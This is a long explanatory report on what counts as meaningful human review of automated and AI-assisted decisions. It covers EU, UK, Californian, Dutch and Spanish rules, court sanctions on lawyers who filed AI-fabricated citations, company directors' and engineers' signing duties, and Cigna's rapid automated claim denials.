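- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The human should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human was involved. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

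The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO is also preparing a statutory code on the subject.

California's privacy regulator has adopted a shorter test, in section 7001(e) of its regulations. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use such technology for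 significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover public benefits agencies.

The Spanish and Dutch regulators pay more attention to working conditions. The AEPD considers whether reviewers face pressure not to disagree with the system, for instance because their employer limits how many decisions they may dispute or because disputing one would count against them. It also considers whether they have enough time. A person overseeing decisions on 100 hundred-page reports a day would have to read about 21 pages a minute. The benefits officer, who has twelve minutes per claim, would have to read a 100-page file at more than eight pages a minute, with no time left to think about it.

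The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) focuses on what a human can notice that an algorithm would miss. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment. If reviewers cannot consider such facts, their decision may still count as solely automated. The document also accepts that reviewers have their own biases, which can be a reason to use an algorithm.

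The table compares the four tests. "Not listed" means the test does not include the element as a separate requirement, though an organisation may still need it in practice.

| Element | Concerns | UK (draft) | California | Netherlands (draft) | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review before the decision takes effect | Power | Yes | Not listed | Yes, under "timing" | Yes |
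| Understanding of the system | Knowledge | Logic, outputs, limits and risks | How to interpret and use the output | Competence and training | Capabilities and limits |
| Information about the case | Knowledge | Data and factors behind the decision | Output and any other relevant information | May go beyond the algorithm's data | Includes data the system ignored |
| Enough time | Conditions for thought | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, under "workload" | Yes, for each decision |
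| Freedom from pressure | Conditions for thought | Not listed | Not listed | Warns about the organisation's interests | Yes |
| Considering the case | Thought | Assess and review | Review and analyse | Weigh individual circumstances | Diligence |

Most of these elements concern cognitive agency, and only the last row concerns cognitive engagement with a particular case. An organisation can prove authority with a job description and knowledge with training records, but neither shows that anyone considered the claim of the woman with the spinal condition. The ICO therefore insists on review in every case and on a record of it, although a reviewer can also fill in the record without considering the case.

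Even so, the tests are fairly demanding when read closely. An officer who does only a plausibility check fails the UK draft's requirement to take into account the data behind the decision. A business's employee who did the same would also fail the Californian test if the file contained relevant information they hadn't looked at. An officer who reads the file first would pass, provided the agency allowed enough time.

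### Why organisations add a reviewer

These tests give organisations a reason to claim human involvement, since meaningful human review takes a decision outside the rules. The ICO found that such claims were common when it studied recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

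The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes evidence suggesting that employers' software did more than support hiring managers' decisions, although most of the employers believed that was all it did. Typically the software scored candidates for "fit", and managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom.

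In the ICO's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions made with human judgement, and it is the rejected candidates, who have more reason to complain, who don't get human judgement.

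Employers have an incentive to keep human review brief. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 applicants would take managers about 167 hours, while a five-second glance at each would take less than three. If the glance is accepted as meaningful involvement, the employer saves more than 160 hours and also avoids the legal safeguards.

For UK employers, those safeguards mean telling people about the decision, letting them make representations, giving them access to a human, and letting them contest the result. The ICO says employers must either apply these safeguards or ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision, which "can work as its own safeguard". But if the reviewer accepts the AI's output without thinking about the case, the candidate gets neither human judgement nor the safeguards, and usually cannot find out.

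The Uber ruling strengthened this incentive because the Court of Appeal held that people can demand an explanation of an algorithm's logic only when the decision was solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the case, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. In February 2025 the EU Court ruled in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. This requires a more substantial explanation, so a firm that wants to keep its methods private has more reason to use a human reviewer.

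The incentive to pretend that a human reviewed a decision is probably strongest under the EU's rules, where automation without one of the three justifications is unlawful. The UK now permits most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation applies the safeguards and does not use sensitive data. A UK employer can therefore automate its rejections openly, which may cost less than reviewing every candidate. This seems better for a rejected candidate than a pretended review, because the employer must tell them and let them object. But the benefit depends on people using their rights. In a Dutch survey cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

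California's regulator faced the same problem when drafting its rules. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, so businesses would have gained less by adding a reviewer. The regulator dropped that category, so a business can avoid the duties entirely by meeting the three-part test.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act removes much of this incentive, because adding a reviewer does not usually take a system outside the Act. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. The listed purposes include filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and evaluating eligibility for public benefits. An exception covers systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not those that profile people. The benefits agency's drafting system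 would almost certainly be high-risk, even if officers read every file.

Article 14 is aimed at the *provider*, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the user organisation to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

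- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The last two items concern power, and most of the others concern knowledge. The item on automation bias comes closest to requiring actual thought, and legislation rarely names a psychological tendency in this way. But it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, and a person can know about automation bias and still give in to it. A provider might respond with a warning in the manual, or with an interface that hides the recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional view. The interface would probably do more for the woman whose statement the draft cut short,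 but Article 14 does not require it.

Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The article does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer, so a benefits agency and a claimant could disagree about whether an officer with forty claims a day has the necessary support, and whether support has to include time.

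Oversight under these articles does not generally require a person to decide each case. Suppose the agency let its system issue decisions without review, while a trained officer monitored error rates, investigated anomalies and could stop the system at any time. That might satisfy Articles 14 and 26. It would not count as meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody would have considered any individual claim before the decision took effect. An agency in the EU has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR.

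The AI Act comes closest to requiring thought about each case in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because two people who look at the same score together may share the same mistake. Uber also required two employees to agree, but the Court of Appeal still found too little evidence of a real review.

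This rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the separate check does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the check where the person affected needs it most.

The Act also reduces the gap that Metikoš identified. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision that significantly affects them. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output, so an organisation cannot avoid the duty to explain just by having a person sign the decision.

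### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. By December 2026 the part on AI had become law, but the part on data protection had not.

The Council gave the AI part its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The most important change for human oversight is a delay to the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The amendments also take machinery out of the Act's direct scope and allow the Commission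 to write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules.

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed, but the Commission has proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. At present, someone can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a human could have made the decision. Under the proposal, as PPC Land describes it, that possibility would not prevent an organisation from deciding by automated means alone. The standard for meaningful human involvement would stay the same, but more organisations could decide without a human, so fewer would need to claim human involvement they don't have.

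The Council agreed its negotiating position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It must now negotiate a final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the new rules take effect, a benefits agency in the EU must comply with Article 22 as it stands. The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to the agency's drafting system for another year.

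## What must lawyers, directors and engineers check before they sign?

### Affidavits at one a minute

Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the American lender GMAC Mortgage, signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one for every working minute. Many were affidavits, in which he swore to personal knowledge of a borrower's loan. Lenders used them to win foreclosure cases without a trial. When borrowers' lawyers questioned him under oath in 2009 and 2010, Stephan admitted he had no personal knowledge of much of what he swore to. He did not check whether the exhibits were attached or sign in front of a notary.

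Staff at other large lenders had worked in much the same way, and the press called them "robo-signers". Several lenders suspended foreclosures in the autumn of 2010. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over the affidavits and other abuses.

Lenders said in their defence that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. That was probably true, but a court accepts an affidavit instead of holding a trial because it assumes that somebody has looked at the file. Chief Justice Hughes gave much the same reason in *Morgan* for deferring to an official's findings.

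Certification always carries the risk that the signer hasn't checked the document properly, because nobody observes the signer's thinking. The law makes the signer responsible, and if something goes wrong, a court or regulator asks whether the inquiry behind the signature was adequate. Lawyers, company directors and engineers all sign documents that other people have drafted, but the law expects quite different checks from each of them before they sign.

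### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper filed in a civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal arguments are supported by existing law or make a non-frivolous case for changing it, and that the factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, has a very similar rule. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote that a lawyer's signature "is not a procedural formality" and that the duty to inquire is nondelegable, so a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

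The test is objective, so an honest belief is no defence if a reasonable person would have checked. The US Supreme Court applied it in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991). A directory publisher had planted false entries in its listings to catch copiers, and accused a competitor of copying ten of them. The publisher apparently believed its accusation, but a judge's clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten listings contained no false information.

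However, "reasonable under the circumstances" is a somewhat flexible standard. The official notes to the 1983 version of the rule list factors such as how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer who had passed the case on. These factors bear on one of the hardest questions in the AI cases, which is how to treat a lawyer who signs a colleague's brief on the day it is due.

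The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, although courts and state regulators often follow the ABA's model rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's results on a sample of contracts with a manual review may not need to check all of its later summaries of similar contracts. The requirements are stricter for court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the AI's analysis as well as its citations, and must correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and any failure to mention controlling authority. Lawyers also may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or do anything else that needs a lawyer's personal judgement.

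The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. The court dropped the proposal after commenters pointed out that existing rules already required accurate filings. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts this history in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* before fining a lawyer under the court's existing powers.

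### *Ayinde* and the people in charge

England has no equivalent of Rule 11, but its lawyers owe duties to the court, which can refer those who breach them to their regulators or start contempt proceedings. The leading judgment on AI is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI.

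Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's research done with AI, must check the results against authoritative sources. She compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee. The court thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them and referred the lawyers to their regulators.

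In the judgment, Sharp also called on people with leadership responsibilities, such as heads of chambers and managing partners, to take practical and effective measures, because guidance on AI had existed for some time and had plainly not worked. She said the court would ask in future cases whether they had taken such measures.

The cases have continued, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October 2026. In November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 judgments from England and Wales that year involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of these, an assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim statement that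 would make a judge weep. The appeal judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement like that. A victim's statement should be the victim's own account, so an AI version would be objectionable even if every fact in it were right.

In another case, a senior prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) suggests that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search. If so, the prosecutor would have caught the error by trying to open the case, whereas a policy on approved AI tools might not have prevented it.

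### Who pays when several lawyers sign

The first well-known American case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing invented cases and then standing by them. Fines have mostly stayed in the thousands of dollars, but judges have added other penalties, especially for lawyers who repeat the mistake or avoid questions about it. In April 2026 a Pennsylvania lawyer who had already paid $2,500 had to pay $5,000 and take classes in AI ethics (Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026)). A Massachusetts judge removed a California lawyer from a case after three flawed filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

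Candour about AI errors helps a great deal. The US District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his errors quickly and taken full responsibility. The lawyer in *Fletcher*, by contrast, at first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The court fined her $2,500, both for the 21 fabrications and misrepresentations it had listed and for her evasive answers.

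The most detailed account of what signers did comes from a patent case, *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). The US District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing briefs with fabricated quotations and citations. Only one of them, Sandeep Seth, had used AI. He was caring for seriously ill relatives at the time and filed without checking the AI's output.

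The lead lawyer, Christopher Joe, had never looked at the briefs. David Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full and understood the arguments in general terms, but he checked no citations because none stood out to him. In the terms of the benefits example, Seth and Joe gave unread approval to some or all of the text, while Cooper did a plausibility check, which does not catch a fabricated quotation that suits the argument.

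Judge Julie Robinson said a "reasonably competent attorney" should know the risks of unverified AI research (The Law Reporters' *AI-generated 'Hallucinations' in Patent Case*, 2026). She based each lawyer's penalty on their role. Joe and a colleague paid $3,000 each, Cooper paid $1,000, and a fifth lawyer, who had drafted some early sections, paid nothing (Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*). The fines totaled $12,000, so Seth's share was $5,000. He also had to report himself to disciplinary authorities.

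A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient towards local counsel in November 2026. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had breached the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

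This is defensible if sanctions should follow blame. A lawyer with only an hour has much less opportunity to check a brief than the lawyer who wrote it, and the 1983 notes to Rule 11 allow for that. But courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one so that somebody the court knows will answer for the filing. In one case, local counsel had sworn to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania that he would remain responsible for a visiting lawyer's conduct and filings. If late delivery excuses local counsel from paying, visiting lawyers have less reason to send drafts early, and local counsel have less reason to insist on it. Local counsel can usually ask for more time or refuse to sign. In *Lexos*, nobody seems to have discussed an extension. The Delaware judge preserved some of this incentive by finding a breach, which may matter more to a lawyer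 than $3,000.

### The chair of the AI subcommittee

*Leiske v. Kidd*, the Court of Chancery case in which Will wrote about signatures, shows that training does not guarantee that a lawyer will check a brief before signing it. Richard Rollo signed a brief containing invented quotations and legal propositions. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool that he used to draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

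The day after the other side exposed the errors, he filed a corrected brief. He removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the rulings. One sentence still cited the case *Perconti* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests usually align with those of the company they serve. *Perconti* is about the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such idea. Anybody who opened the case would have seen this, so the corrected brief is fairly strong evidence that nobody had, even after the warning.

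In July 2026, Will ordered Rollo to give more detail about his conduct as a signer than courts usually require. He had to provide a timeline of who had entered the prompts and how the output got into the brief, describe his instructions to the paralegal, and state whether he had personally reviewed the judicial opinions before filing the correction. In November she ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. She did not send him on an AI ethics course, because he had already completed several and led training on the subject.

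His firm paid nothing. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Brinsa explains that Will found such circumstances in the firm's policy, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and in its training, which more than 200 employees had completed. This rewards firms for the kind of measures that *Ayinde* requires. But the policy and training showed only that the firm's lawyers could have checked AI output, and the same evidence could protect a firm whose lawyers regularly fail to check it.

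### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited count in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which a judge may have used AI. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334.

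But the rate now seems to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. In February, Elrod had written that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

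The figures fit Charlotin's view better, though the counts for the most recent quarters may rise as he finds more decisions. They also include many cases in which people represented themselves. When Elrod wrote, only 239 of the recorded cases involved American lawyers. More importantly, the database can include only errors that a court noticed. A citation to a non-existent case is easy to notice, but a misleading description of a real one may get past both sides and the judge. Elrod thought errors were already shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones.

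### Whether the case exists and whether the argument is sound

A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted argument could ask, in rising order of difficulty:

- Does the cited case exist?
- Does the quotation appear in it?
- Does the case support the point?
- Is there a more important case that the draft leaves out?
- Is this the right argument for the client to make?

A clerk or a database search can answer the first two questions. The third requires somebody to read the case, and the last two require a lawyer's judgement about the whole dispute.

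Courts concentrate on the accuracy of the authorities a filing cites, which is easier to check than whether any are missing. A new Florida rule requires anyone who signs a filing to confirm that every authority exists and is accurately cited, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). In *Standing Order 26-01* (2026), the Kansas federal court reserves the power to demand a sworn statement that the filer has personally verified the accuracy of each authority. Neither measure requires the signer to consider authorities missing from the filing.

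The *Lexos* judgment does reach the third question. One brief used an invented quotation from a real case, *Liquid Dynamics*, to argue that a court should not exclude an expert merely for using the wrong reading of a patent. The appeals court in that case had in fact upheld the exclusion of an expert's evidence for roughly that reason. Checking the quotation would have saved the lawyers a fine, and reading the case might also have led them to change their argument. But the judge could reach the third question only because the other side had already supplied a table listing the false citations.

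Courts have good reasons to hold back on the harder questions. Rule 11 permits weak arguments as long as they are not frivolous, because the law develops partly through arguments that first seemed weak. It is also the opposing lawyers' job to attack bad reasoning, and a lawyer who makes a poor argument usually loses, which is a kind of penalty. It takes more work to prove that an inquiry was inadequate than that a quotation is false. In the *Fletcher* litigation, for example, a trial judge ordered a lawyer to pay about $20,000 under Rule 11 for suing without even a minimal investigation of the facts. The Fifth Circuit vacated that order because the lawyer needed a greater opportunity to defend his investigation. The same court then fined his colleague for fabricated quotations, which the judges could check by opening the cases.

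Courts therefore sanction lawyers mainly for the errors that software will soon be best at preventing. Software has not always prevented them. In January 2026 a Pennsylvania judge imposed a $4,000 sanction over eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research tool (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026)). But if tools become reliable on citations, a lawyer could sign an AI-drafted brief without reading it, and the courts' present methods would rarely detect this, even though the ABA's standard would still require the lawyer to have reviewed the analysis.

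Some firms have set themselves a higher standard after being caught. Langham (2026) describes one that now requires the responsible lawyer to download and thoroughly review a PDF of the judicial opinion behind every quotation, and someone else to audit the filing. A PDF proves only that somebody downloaded it, but a lawyer who has the opinion open has a chance to notice a case like *Liquid Dynamics*.

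### Directors must read the accounts

The law on company accounts requires more than verification. Australian directors must declare whether, in their opinion, the company's accounts comply with accounting standards and give a true and fair view of its finances. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered what directors must do before giving that opinion.

Centro, a shopping-centre group, approved accounts for 2007 that classified about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The accounts also omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the end of the financial year. The directors had relied on Centro's finance staff and its auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, neither of whom had raised the errors with them. The directors argued that this reliance was reasonable and that the board papers were long and complex.

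Justice Middleton rejected this. Directors may delegate the preparation of accounts and may rely on specialists for much else, but each director must personally read the accounts, understand them and bring an enquiring mind to them. They do not need an accountant's expertise. Centro's directors could have spotted the errors because they already knew about the debts and the guarantees. He also said that a board can control the information it receives, so it was up to the directors to solve the problem of having too much to read.

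*Healey* therefore requires directors to think about the content of the accounts. A director who had verified that every number matched Centro's ledger would still have failed this test, because the figures were real but wrongly classified. The court asked directors only to compare the accounts with their own knowledge of the business, not to redo the work.

The penalties were mild, as in many of the AI cases. The court declared that the non-executive directors had breached their duties, but did not fine or ban them. It fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years.

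The judgment applies naturally to AI summaries of board papers. A director who reads a two-page summary of a 300-page pack has controlled the volume of information, as Middleton suggested, but has let a program determine what is left out. The Australian Institute of Company Directors advises its members to treat such summaries as an aid to reading the papers, not a substitute. For the accounts, a summary is almost certainly not enough under *Healey*. The position is less clear for other papers, since directors have always relied on executives' summaries of operational matters. It probably matters whether the board has chosen what the summary must cover, and whether the director goes to the full paper when something in the summary conflicts with what they know. An AI tool can also help a director meet the standard, for example by explaining an accounting rule or listing the debts that fall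 due within a year.

### Engineers must direct the work

Lawyers and directors may wait for a draft before they start thinking, but professional engineers in the United States must, at least in principle, be involved earlier. State laws require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for many structures, and the engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". Definitions vary by state, but they generally involve direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers says the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, and that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not qualify.

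The rule is stricter because a finished drawing does not record everything that went into it. An engineer reviewing a beam can check that it will carry the stated load, but the drawing may not show how the designer chose that load, which alternatives the designer rejected or which soil tests nobody ordered. The rule is also stricter because a mistake can kill people before any opponent or auditor finds it.

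The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows how the rule assigns responsibility. A change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak. The engineers said the steel fabricator customarily designed such connections, but custom could not transfer the responsibility that came with the seal. Missouri's licensing authorities revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the engineer whose seal was on the drawings, and an appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988.

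The Society's Board of Ethical Review applied responsible charge to AI in Case 24-02. The Board's opinions guide the profession but do not bind licensing boards. In the hypothetical case, an engineer used an AI system to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and AI-assisted drafting tools to produce design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main claims with professional journals, but gave the design documents only a high-level review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them.

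On accuracy, the board accepted the engineer's use of AI to write the report because the engineer was competent in the subject and had verified the content. It criticised the engineer for giving the client's confidential information to a public AI tool without permission. Although it did not object to AI as such, it also found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design documents.

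The engineer handled the report properly, but did so largely by reviewing a finished draft, which the Society's own definition seems to rule out for a design. One explanation is that the engineer had already done the thinking about the contaminant and used AI mainly to write it up. For a design, the equivalent would be to set the loads, materials and safety margins, have the AI produce options within them, and examine the important choices as they arise. An engineer who works this way can let AI do most of the calculation and drafting, but asking for a complete design and then inspecting it is not enough, however careful the inspection.

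### One report under three standards

Suppose a company owns an old dam, and an AI system drafts a 90-page safety report from sensor readings and inspection notes. According to the draft, the wall has not moved since 2024. The draft reports the readings correctly, but the readings are flat because the sensor failed that year. An engineer will seal the report. The board will use it to decide how much to set aside in the accounts for repairs, and a lawyer will cite it in court against neighbours who say the dam is unsafe.

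The lawyer opens the report, checks that it contains the sentence about the wall, and cites the right page. That probably satisfies Rule 11, because a lawyer can reasonably rely on a sealed engineering report for a technical fact unless something suggests it is wrong. If the client had mentioned a broken sensor, or the neighbours had produced photographs of new cracks, a reasonable inquiry would have to go further.

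The directors have to read the accounts and understand why they include no provision for repairs. *Healey* does not require them to inspect the sensor or, probably, to read all 90 pages. But a director who remembers approving emergency work on a leak in 2025 should ask how a leaking wall can have stayed perfectly still. Reading "no movement, no repairs needed" in an AI summary would not excuse the failure to ask.

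The engineer should have been involved before the draft existed, choosing the measurements the conclusion would depend on and making sure the instruments worked. An engineer who did this would probably have found the dead sensor in the first week. An engineer who first sees the report when it is finished could read every page, agree with all of it and still have no right to seal it, even if the sensor had worked and the wall really had not moved. To seal it properly, the engineer would have to go back to the choice of measurements and take control of the analysis from there.

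## What must a doctor decide when AI has already recommended an answer?

At American health insurers, doctors called medical directors decide whether a plan should pay for treatment that another doctor ordered. They might first see a claim after software has marked it for refusal, whereas engineers are not allowed to seal a design that they first see when it is finished. Most plans pay only for care that is *medically necessary*, which roughly means that it suits the patient's condition by accepted medical standards.

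Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told the newsroom ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policies and apply medical expertise. The rules for approvals are less strict. In California, for instance, an insurer's staff may approve a request, but only a competent clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary.

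### How Cigna's PxDx works

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, has used a faster process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for more than a decade. Each claim has one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis, and software checks whether Cigna's policies accept that procedure for that diagnosis. If they do, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, who signs off the denial. According to The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after the patient has had the treatment, and pays 94% of claims automatically.

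This software simply matches codes, and Cigna Healthcare (2023) described it as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A programmer would probably call any fixed procedure for matching codes an algorithm, but the label matters less than whether the doctor decided anything after the software found a mismatch.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of about 78 full-time doctors for two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 at a time.

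Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It also disputed the 1.2-second figure as inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out the positions of Cigna and the patients suing it. Cigna says there that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. If ProPublica is right, doctors approved the software's result unread in most of these denials. Cigna's account would make the reviews closer to plausibility checks, since it does not list the patient's medical records among the things the doctors reviewed.

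Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a medical director's review, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had previously often been cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a full review cost more than that, refusing these claims would save money only if Cigna skipped the review. Cigna says that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, not to its own profits.

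Cigna's best argument is that its coverage policy may leave a doctor nothing to judge. If research shows that a test helps only patients with certain diagnoses, a doctor who studies the diagnosis code for five minutes adds little. But a code can leave out the facts that matter. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary".

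On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though documenting one would have required a test. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have considered the records and still reached a poor conclusion, so longer reviews would not have prevented every wrong denial. But that doctor at least gave a reason specific to van Terheyden, which he could dispute. However, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

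### *Kisting-Leung* and the doctor who pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director's decision on medical necessity, and that a program had made the decision instead. Cigna answered that its doctors used the program and signed the denials, so a medical director had decided.

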